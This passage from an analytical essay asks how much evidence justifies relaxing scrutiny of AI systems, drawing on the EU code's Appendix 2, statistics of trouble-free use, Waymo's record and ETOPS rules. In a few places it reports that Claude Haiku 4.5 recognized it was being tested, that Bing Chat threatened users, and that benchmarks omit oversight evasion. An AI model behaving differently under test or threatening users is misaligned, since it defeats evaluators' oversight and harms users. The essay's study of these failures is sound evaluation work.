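If a model passes, independent outside experts do not need to evaluate it before release. The developer also does not have to give such experts free access afterwards, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also stop sending the AI Office updates every six months. The developer still has to write a report and justify the comparison in it.

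Almost all of these exemptions reduce what outsiders can see. The developer chooses the reference, runs the benchmarks and judges whether the differences matter. If it concludes that its model passes, the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might have found a mistake in the comparison. The AI Office can still read the justification, so catching such mistakes depends largely on how closely its staff examine it.

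The rule seems to avoid the long chains of comparisons found in the 510(k) route. A model that skipped parts of the assessment has not completed it, so on a natural reading it cannot become the reference for the next one. Each new model would then be compared directly with one that had either been through the full assessment or predated the code.

If the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or meet all the duties it had avoided. That limit is sensible if, for example, the developer turns out to know too little about another company's model, but it would be a long time to wait if the reference turned out to be dangerous. Even then, the chapter's other rules allow a developer to keep a model on the market only while its risks are acceptable.

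### What light benchmarks and old models let through

A light benchmark is more informative when a model fails it than when it succeeds. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the AI Office, discuss a test called HonestCyberEval in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. The test gives a model the part of a program that contains a security flaw and asks it to find and exploit the flaw. A real attacker would have to search the whole program, so a model that clearly fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in practice. Success is only a weak sign of danger and calls for harder, more expensive tests.

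A benchmark is also uninformative when models have nearly maxed it out. Suppose the reference model and the new model both score 98 out of 100 on a set of cybersecurity questions. The new model passes the second test of Appendix 2, but it might be far better at carrying out a long attack on its own, which the questions don't measure. Equal scores are much more reassuring when both models fail most of the questions.

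Some risks barely appear in popular benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six of them according to the EU code's list of dangerous abilities and tendencies. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2 percent concerned its unreliability. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. A developer therefore could not use these benchmarks to argue that a model posed no greater risk of loss of control. This does not show that Appendix 2 fails, because it requires benchmarks relevant to the risk in question, and these six were mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

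Even a relevant test can mislead if the model recognizes it. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5 on why the company withheld full results from a set of tests on extreme misbehaviour. In all three basic scenarios, the model had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. Haiku is the small model in Campos's example, the kind that Appendix 2 is meant to exempt. Although small models are usually less capable than their larger counterparts, they are not necessarily better behaved.

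Small models are also cheap, so companies can run huge numbers of them. Samwald and colleagues list the number of users and the ability to run many copies at once among the sources of systemic risk. Benchmark scores measure neither, so a developer has to consider both under the first and third tests.

Accepting models from before July 2025 resembles the 510(k) system, whose oldest predicates were also exempt from prior review. Safety practice at that time was uneven. Campos notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 well before the report on its safety tests, and that it was unclear whether the company had run the tests before the release. Under Appendix 2, such a model can still be a reference if its developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, though a lack of such grounds is much weaker evidence than a completed assessment.

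The exemption's risk is limited because a new model must score no higher than the old one. The strongest models of late 2026 are far ahead of those of mid-2025 and could not pass, so the rule mainly helps small or weak models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply with the AI Act. But a company that withdrew an old model before the deadline would presumably never have to assess it, and Appendix 2 doesn't require a reference model to still be on sale. A discontinued model could therefore remain a reference indefinitely, much like the abandoned hips in the ASR XL's ancestry. The AI Office could close this gap by requiring a full assessment of any reference model after August 2027.

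Enforcement of the code changed in 2026 without any change to its text. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the office and the code's signatories discussed monitoring after release in July, but does not mention Appendix 2. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promises a review of the code at least every two years, so the first is due by mid-2027.

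The new powers let the AI Office test a developer's claim of similarity, but the office may struggle to judge what it finds. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the office enforces the rules using definitions that developers partly set themselves, including what "safe" means and when to stop testing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds biological risk evaluations hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Comparing two models from the same company avoids some of these differences.

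### Whether AI as a whole can become normal

Some people want to settle the question for AI in general instead of one component at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" uses the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

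Their first premise is that AI affects society when people use it, and that use spreads slowly. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that AI is already spreading quickly, including among professionals such as doctors, who can consult a chatbot without waiting for their hospital to adopt one. The figures for working hours are now too old to show who is right. Even if use spreads slowly on average, a single organization could move quickly. The insurer could hand all 10,000 claims to its component in a day.

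The essay's second premise is that high-stakes uses spread especially slowly because of safety demands. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices, and found that most systems for predicting things like crime or child abuse still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Slow adoption is a poor argument for relaxing scrutiny, because scrutiny partly causes the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make that argument, and they want new high-stakes uses regulated as they appear.

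They then separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but think people can limit the power they give it. They also expect AI to far surpass people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, and predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander and colleagues see no reason for progress to stop near the human level. AI's advances in mathematics and software since then favour the critics, and the essay's claim that AI has had a modest effect on real software engineering is out of date. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof, whereas nobody can check an election forecast until the votes are counted.

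The essay's discussion of control is its most useful part for someone deciding whether to relax scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when a person has to approve every decision, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and the person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. Their argument supports replacing a weak human check with a better check. But some of these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in testing as in use, and the Haiku results give reason to doubt that.

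They also expect markets, with help from regulators, to punish careless companies. Among self-driving car firms, Waymo had a cautious reputation and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and headed for closure. But a car crash is much easier to see than an overpaid claim, so market pressure would do less to correct the claims component.

Narayanan and Kapoor later explained in *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. They then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several of their critics. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI with very broad human-level abilities, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. They also agreed that nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue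 the goals people intend, and that AI must not control critical systems. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when strong AGI will arrive, and even Narayanan and Kapoor treat "normal" as a judgment that could change.

Narrow kinds of AI can become normal as a class. Few offices assign someone to check every decision a spam filter makes, because its job is limited and its mistakes usually do little harm. Nobody could fill in the insurer's table for AI as a whole, because it includes spam filters, sepsis predictors and agents that can spend money. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend regulating AI sector by sector. Even if the insurer accepted their whole argument, it would still need evidence that this version of its component can pay windscreen claims without a person checking each one.

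## How much trouble-free use is enough evidence

Suppose staff check 3,000 claims the component has handled and find no serious mistakes. That is encouraging, but a component that makes serious mistakes too often could still pass this check by luck. The insurer can calculate how likely that is if the claims resemble those the component will handle later and staff would have noticed a mistake.

### The rule of three

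Let p be the share of claims that the component gets seriously wrong. If the mistakes are independent, so that one does not make another more likely, the chance of n claims in a row without a serious mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. A component that gets 1 claim in 1,000 seriously wrong has about a 5 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of handling 3,000 claims without a serious mistake, and a worse component has a smaller chance. After 3,000 such claims, the insurer can therefore have 95 percent confidence that the serious error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the most it will tolerate.

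The same calculation works for other numbers of claims. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is known as the *rule of three*, and it gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n independent cases with no failures. For example, 300 claims with no failures support only a failure rate below about 1 in 100.

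The 95 percent describes the test, which a component at or beyond the limit would pass at most one time in twenty. It is not the chance that this particular component is good enough, because that also depends on how good such components usually are.

If staff find one mistake, the insurer has to calculate the chance of seeing at most one. When the expected number of mistakes is m, that chance is e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m), which falls to 5 percent when m is about 4.74. The insurer therefore needs about 4,740 claims instead of 3,000. With two mistakes it needs about 6,300, and with four about 9,150.

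The insurer should choose the number of claims and the permitted number of mistakes before it starts. Suppose it plans to check 3,000 claims but extends the test to 4,740 if it finds one mistake. A component that gets exactly 1 in 1,000 wrong then has two chances to pass, and passes about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

A test that permits no mistakes also rejects many good components. A component that gets 1 claim in 2,000 wrong has half the error rate the insurer allows, yet it would pass a 3,000-claim test only 22 percent of the time. A fairer test would cover a full month's 10,000 claims and permit up to four serious mistakes. The same component would then pass 44 percent of the time, and one that gets 1 in 10,000 wrong would pass almost always. A component at the insurer's limit would pass only about 3 percent of the time. Staff already check every claim at this stage,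 so the larger test need not add much work, although they would have to decide each claim before seeing the component's answer.

Lower error rates soon become impractical to test. To support a rate below 1 in a million, the insurer would need 3 million clean claims, or 25 years of work at 10,000 a month. It could run the component on old claims much faster, but someone would still have to establish the right answer to each one. At five minutes a claim, that would take 250,000 hours, or 25 years of work for the insurer's five checkers.

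### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before anyone used AI to pay claims. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less strict than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

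Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce the first failure. One failure is too few to estimate a rate with any precision.

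Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement trends of six programs and estimated how long engineers would need to find the last fault keeping each program from the target. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults causing the most failures appear first, so testers spend more and more time looking for faults that matter less. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

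They also calculate that, if an observer knows nothing else about a program, t hours without a failure give it an even chance of running for another t hours without one. The chance of getting through a further s hours is t/(t + s). Counting claims instead of hours, 3,000 clean claims would give the component only a 23 percent chance of getting through the next 10,000 without a serious mistake. The insurer can accept that because it tolerates ten serious mistakes a month, but an airline cannot accept similar odds for a crash.

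### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the best test so far of how much an AI system's record can establish, because people have driven enough to provide a good comparison. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would need about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could provide some evidence about injury rates.

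Waymo's cars have now driven almost the distance in the first calculation. Waymo reports that they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of people driving passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas, giving extra weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. By this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

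The injury figures are strong evidence, but the question about deaths is still open. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, so even a large improvement would be hard to distinguish from luck. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately. The national rate also includes motorcycles and fast roads, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them.

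Waymo has an interest in these results, but outside researchers have reached similar ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, describes its study in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. Overall, there were 68 percent fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 4 percent higher than human drivers'.

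Both comparisons use ordinary drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. They show that the cars improve on the driving people actually do, which is the relevant comparison for many decisions, but not that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. They also show nothing about other companies' cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage. For other operators, they can compare the kinds of crash but not how often the cars crash.

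### How a clean record can mislead

The rule of three depends on assumptions that hold fairly well for coin flips but badly for AI. The easiest one to overlook is that failures are independent. When a human driver misreads a road sign, most other drivers will still read it correctly, but every copy of an AI system may make the same mistake.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven others in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covered 3,871 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. Thousands of cars that share a flaw don't provide thousands of independent tests of it. They may all have clean records only because none has met the situation that exposes it.

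Shared software also makes a flaw easier to remove once someone has found it, because a company can update the whole fleet at once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* links 12 traffic citations from the autumn of 2025 to how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, and describes a software update that reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Such updates do not make the remaining flaws independent of one another.

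If claims are dependent, the insurer's 3,000 claims may contain much less evidence than they seem to. If they came from 300 hailstorms and the ten claims from each storm were nearly identical, the insurer would have closer to 300 independent cases, and the upper bound would be about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) handles one form of dependence by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the chance that a failure comes straight after another failure. An average can also hide how failures are spread over time. Ten bad payments a month could mean a few each week, or none for eleven months and then 120 in a day when a shop changes the layout of its receipts.

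Future use also has to resemble past use. Waymo's good record on ordinary streets gave little information about freeway construction zones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability is always relative to a particular environment. A program that rarely fails for one user may fail often for another whose inputs differ. This is why the insurer recorded the component's operating conditions before counting anything. Changing the model raises a similar problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats tests as evidence only for the version tested, and expresses doubt that results from earlier versions of machine-learning software can be reused.

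Attackers break the same assumption on purpose. Suppose an odd phrase on a receipt makes the component approve a false claim, and only one honest claim in 100,000 contains the phrase. A random check of 3,000 claims would have a 97 percent chance of missing it. A fraudster who discovered the phrase could put it in every claim and sell it to others. The rule of three may still give a correct bound for honest customers, but to learn about dishonest ones, the insurer has to pay people to try to fool the component.

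A record can also be clean because nobody reported the failures. If staff notice only one serious mistake in five, 3,000 claims with no reported mistakes provide about as much evidence as 600 claims in which every serious mistake would be noticed, and the upper bound rises to 1 in 200. Few customer complaints would be even weaker evidence. Companies may also prefer not to publicize failures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes.

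Missing reports can distort a comparison in either direction. People fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, according to IIHS, so police records make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo corrects for this when it counts injury crashes but not serious injuries, because it has no good estimate of how many serious injuries go unreported. Mileage is also missing for most driverless cars. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had to estimate the total for all companies by scaling up Waymo's figures, using two estimates of Waymo's share, 49 percent and 68 percent, so any crash rate calculated from that total would be rough.

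Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test, which is why Anthropic did not trust some of its results for Claude Haiku 4.5. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because a larger sample reduces the effect of luck but not a consistent bias. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have detected it. Test results can also mislead without any deception by the model, because a neat, invented claim with no spelling mistakes might be easier to handle than a real one.

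The insurer can avoid much of this problem by testing on real claims. It can let the component decide each claim as usual, then pick a random sample for staff to decide before any money goes out. Because the sample is picked afterwards, the component has no way to distinguish checked claims from unchecked ones. This works less well for rare and dangerous situations, such as an agent finding a password it should not use, because testers usually have to stage them.

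### What can add to a record

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that claims of very low failure rates require strong evidence from sources other than testing. In older kinds of engineering, much of that evidence comes from knowing how a thing works. If a beam holds twice the load it will ever carry, an engineer has good reason to expect it to hold the normal load too. The same reasoning doesn't work for software, which can handle a million difficult inputs and fail on an easy one that combines two unusual features.

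Some parts of a system are still simple enough to understand fully. The insurer's $2,000 cap, for example, could be a few lines of ordinary code in the payment system that reject anything larger. A programmer can read those lines and test them at $1,999, $2,000 and $2,001. That gives much better assurance about the largest single payment than any number of trouble-free claims, as long as the component cannot change the code.

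Limits on damage reduce how much evidence the insurer needs, because it can tolerate more mistakes when each one costs less. But a cap on single payments does not limit the total. With a cap of $2,000, a flaw that affected all 10,000 claims in a month could cost the insurer up to $20 million. The insurer therefore also needs a limit on total payments, which it can set a little above the normal amount.

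Independent testing helps when the tester can find failures that the developer missed or would rather not report. Testers who share the developer's data and methods add less. The same applies when a second AI model checks the first. If two models each get 1 claim in 1,000 wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only one claim in a million. But some claims are hard for any model. If the second model misses a tenth of the first one's mistakes, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Experiments with separately written programs had shown by 1993 that having several versions helped, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent.

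Near misses can provide evidence long before serious failures do, as they did in anesthesia. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists no other incident behind the recall of 3,791 vehicles that followed. One event was enough because it revealed a weakness the cars shared, which millions of miles on dry roads would not have revealed.

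Organizations can also treat near misses as successes because nothing terrible happened. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successful flights are weak evidence of safety because, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 percent.

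Bayesian statistics also offers a formal way to combine a record with what people knew beforehand. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. When there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify every detail of it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that inventing those details can lead to "dangerously unsound reasoning". It recommends conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

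For example, suppose the insurer has good reason to be 90 percent confident that the component makes a serious mistake in no more than 1 claim in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts that 90 percent at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10 percent just above 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable component is hardest to detect. The odds that the component is acceptable start at 9 to 1. The better component is slightly more likely to handle a claim without a serious mistake, so each clean claim multiplies the odds by about 1.0009. After about 830 clean claims the odds reach 19 to 1, which is a 95 percent probability that the component is within the limit.

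That is far fewer than 3,000 claims, but only because the insurer started out 90 percent confident. If it had started at 50 percent, it would need almost 3,300. Littlewood and Strigini show how much experience a strong starting belief requires. After n successes in n attempts, and with no other knowledge, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successful components built in the same way would therefore justify about 92 percent confidence in an eleventh, much more than a sales presentation would. But this holds only if the eleventh is similar to the others, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

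*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the conservative method to Kalra and Paddock's question about mileage. Other researchers have extended the method to changes in use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) notes that when a driverless car moves to a new area, assessors tend to count its old record either in full or not at all, and proposes counting part of it instead. An insurer extending its component from windscreens to bicycles could also count part of the old record, but it would have to justify the fraction it chose.

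Very low rates are hard to demonstrate, even with strong prior evidence. If the insurer wanted to show a rate below 1 in a million and was already 90 percent confident of 1 in 10 million, it would still need about 830,000 clean claims, which would take almost seven years.

### When demanding proof does harm

People could reasonably object that nobody asks human workers for this kind of proof. A new driver takes a short test, and a new claims handler might get a few weeks of supervision. If regulators had insisted on 275 million miles without a death before letting driverless cars carry passengers, Waymo could not have collected the record that now suggests its cars prevent most injury crashes. Kalra and Groves (2017) raise the same trade-off in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, asking how policymakers should weigh small short-term risks against larger safety gains later. This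 is Huber's argument, with the added point that early use can also improve the technology.

How much evidence is enough depends partly on choosing the right target. If experienced staff get 1 claim in 400 seriously wrong, 1,200 claims without a serious error are enough to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the component does better. The insurer might still want the component's serious error rate to reach 1 in 1,000 before ending the checks, but if the component is already more accurate than staff, the insurer should not leave them to decide claims alone in the meantime.

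An organization can also collect evidence while limiting how much can go wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this called "confidence bootstrapping". The operator starts with a small deployment and calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance of getting through the next period without a failure. The operator then expands the deployment as the record grows and the bound improves. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a component with 3,000 clean claims has a 91 percent chance of getting through the next 300 without a serious mistake, but a 23 percent chance of getting through the next 10,000. Waymo also expanded gradually. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then moved into San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

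This seems a good reply for claims and a fairly good one for cars, where even a fatal crash kills few people and investigators can learn from it. It fails when a single mistake could be catastrophic, because a small deployment makes the catastrophe less likely but no less severe. It also fails if nobody collects the evidence. IIHS considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars, and companies still don't have to report their mileage. Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence about AI's risks is a reason to pass rules that produce evidence, not to wait. One such rule, requiring companies to publish their mileage, would cost little and help companies with safe cars prove it.

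### Matching the evidence to the harm

How much evidence is enough depends mainly on how much harm one failure could do. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but accepts that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely low failure rates. The table lists evidence that could justify relaxing special scrutiny at each level of harm. The numbers assume that cases are independent and come from real use, so an organization that doubts either assumption should ask for more evidence.

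| Worst likely result of one failure | Example | Evidence that could suffice |
|---|---|---|
| A nuisance that staff can easily reverse | A customer gets the same reminder twice | About 300 clean cases, supporting a rate below 1 in 100, and an easy way to report mistakes |
| A limited loss that staff can usually correct | A wrong payment of up to $2,000 | 10,000 claims with at most four serious mistakes, judged by staff who have not seen the component's answers; separate results for each kind of claim and customer; deliberate attempts at fraud; limits on single and total payments |
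| Serious harm to one person | A wrongly refused claim for urgent medical treatment | A clearly lower rate of serious mistakes than people doing the same work; an outside study; a system for reporting near misses; use that expands only as the record grows |
| A few deaths at a time | A driverless car hits a pedestrian | Far fewer serious injuries than with human drivers over many millions of miles; outside analysis of crashes and near misses; evidence about the main causes of fatal crashes; continued special scrutiny of deaths until there are enough miles to compare them |
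| Many deaths, or damage that nobody can contain | Software with full control of an airliner | No practical amount of trouble-free use; a well-understood and independently tested safeguard that prevents the catastrophe even if the component fails, or else special scrutiny stays |

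## Lifting scrutiny in stages and setting conditions for its return

Even strong evidence can be wrong, and a component that was safe at approval can get worse. An organization can limit the damage by lifting scrutiny in stages and setting *return conditions*, events or thresholds fixed in advance that restore scrutiny. American aviation regulators did both when they let twin-engine airliners fly far out over the ocean.

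### Twin-engine airliners far from land

For decades, US rules normally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. The FAA (2007) attributes this limit to the reliability of engines when regulators wrote the rule. Airliners with three or four engines had no such limit. By the 1980s engines had become much more reliable, and airlines wanted to fly twins between the United States and Europe.

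The FAA raised the limit in steps, to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, then to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific when weather or airport conditions ruled out a 180-minute route. The 2007 rule turned these special permissions into regulations and allowed 240 minutes or more in some remote areas. Regulators call such flights ETOPS, which originally stood for extended range operation with two-engine airplanes.

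Both the aircraft and the airline need approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* normally requires each combination of aircraft and engine to have 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide, with each hour flown by a twin-engine aircraft counting as two. The FAA may accept fewer if other evidence compensates. It also checks the in-flight shutdown rate, which is how often engines stop or crews shut them down, averaged over 12 months. Airlines have separate, mostly looser limits on this rate.

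| Longest permitted flight to an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours allowed for the world fleet | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours above which an airline must review its operations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An aircraft with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get the 120-minute approval only if its manufacturer lists changes that would bring the rate down to 0.02. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline also needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before flying 180-minute ones. The FAA could shorten both periods.

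The main danger is that a twin-engine aircraft loses both engines. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) models this risk, assuming engines fail independently, as proportional to the square of the shutdown rate, the length of the route, and the average distance to an airport. Halving the shutdown rate therefore cuts the risk to a quarter. If an aircraft goes from 120 minutes at a rate of 0.05 to 180 minutes at 0.02 on a route of the same length, its risk of losing both engines falls by about three quarters, even if its average distance from an airport grows by half. The FAA was letting twins fly farther from airports while requiring a lower overall risk.

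It also demanded more maintenance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* requires a specially trained mechanic to check the important systems immediately before each ETOPS flight. Airlines must compare the oil added to each engine with its usual consumption, because a sudden increase can reveal a fault. One mechanic normally may not work on both engines during the same visit, since a single mistake could then disable both. If the airline can't avoid this, a second qualified person must supervise and someone must test the work. Airlines must report every unplanned shutdown within 96 hours and investigate its cause. They also need the FAA's agreement before substantially changing their maintenance or training procedures.

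If an airline exceeds its allowed engine-shutdown rate, it has to look for common causes and report to the FAA within 30 days. It does not automatically lose its approval, mainly because a single shutdown can put a small fleet over the limit. In the FAA's example, 100 twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year and could have seven shutdowns while staying below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. With ten aircraft, one shutdown produces a rate of 0.014, and it counts against the airline for a full year. The FAA therefore investigates further only if shutdowns continue and the airline's corrections seem inadequate. If it finds a common cause or a systemic problem, it can shorten the permitted distance or withdraw the approval until the airline has fixed the problem.

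Manufacturers must keep the world fleet within its limit by telling airlines what to change. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they report on the fleet's reliability every month, though the FAA may accept quarterly reports once the fleet has stayed within the limit long enough. If the fleet exceeds the limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers for a remedy and can order changes or withdraw the aircraft's approval.

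ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while engine shutdown rates fell to less than half those of the 1980s. The FAA credits the ETOPS rules with much of the improvement. Engines would probably have improved somewhat anyway, but reliability at least did not suffer as the limits loosened.

### Why engines suited this approach

Engine shutdowns are easy to count, although airlines did argue about whether a brief loss of power should qualify. Shutdowns were also frequent enough to measure. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, the expected number in 250,000 engine-hours is five, but a count of five would be compatible with a true rate as high as 0.042. Even zero shutdowns in that time would not quite have shown that the rate was below 0.01, because the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.012. Investigating the cause of each shutdown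 therefore added a lot of information beyond the count.

Most importantly, crews usually survived the failures the FAA was counting, because a twin-engine plane can fly on one engine. The world-fleet rate includes flights that stay close to airports, so manufacturers could collect evidence for long ocean crossings on routes where a plane was near a runway if an engine shut down. This works because an engine runs in much the same way over land and sea. An insurer can collect evidence similarly by letting its component decide claims while staff still check them, as long as the component doesn't behave differently when staff stop checking.

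The shutdown rate is a poor guide to failures that affect both engines. In August 2001 a twin-engine airliner leaked fuel unnoticed, lost both engines and glided to an airport in the eastern Atlantic. The FAA described that landing, and a similar one in 1983, as extremely lucky. Defense Daily pointed out that even if only one shutdown in 1,000 had a common cause, losing both engines would be far from "extremely improbable". At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, two independent failures within three hours would happen about once in 400 million flight hours, but a common cause behind one shutdown in 1,000 would disable both engines about once in 25 million. Because of these incidents, the 2007 rule required new designs to warn the crew about low fuel while they could still divert safely.

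Work on ETOPS also revealed risks in older aircraft. A Boeing study found that if a four-engine airliner lost cabin pressure in the middle of a 16-hour flight, it might not have enough fuel to reach either end of its route at an altitude where people can breathe. Operators replied that 35 years of experience showed they needed no new rules. The FAA answered that their routes had changed, with more flights over the poles and fewer airports to divert to. It extended the fuel and fire-protection rules to passenger aircraft with three or four engines on the most remote routes, but did not require the extra maintenance for these aircraft because they had engines in reserve.

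A technology can also qualify without staged experience. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a route called early ETOPS, which let manufacturers replace years of service with tests and proof that they had removed the faults known from earlier aircraft. This meant a good design didn't have to wait while it accumulated hours in service. But the route depended on engineers knowing why earlier engines had failed, and developers can seldom explain an AI model's mistakes that well.

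### Rules for sampling in factories

Factories have a simpler system for deciding how much to check. Under the international standard ISO 2859-1, inspectors take a random sample from each batch and accept the batch if the sample has no more than a set number of defects. They begin with "normal" inspection and move to reduced or tightened inspection depending on the results.

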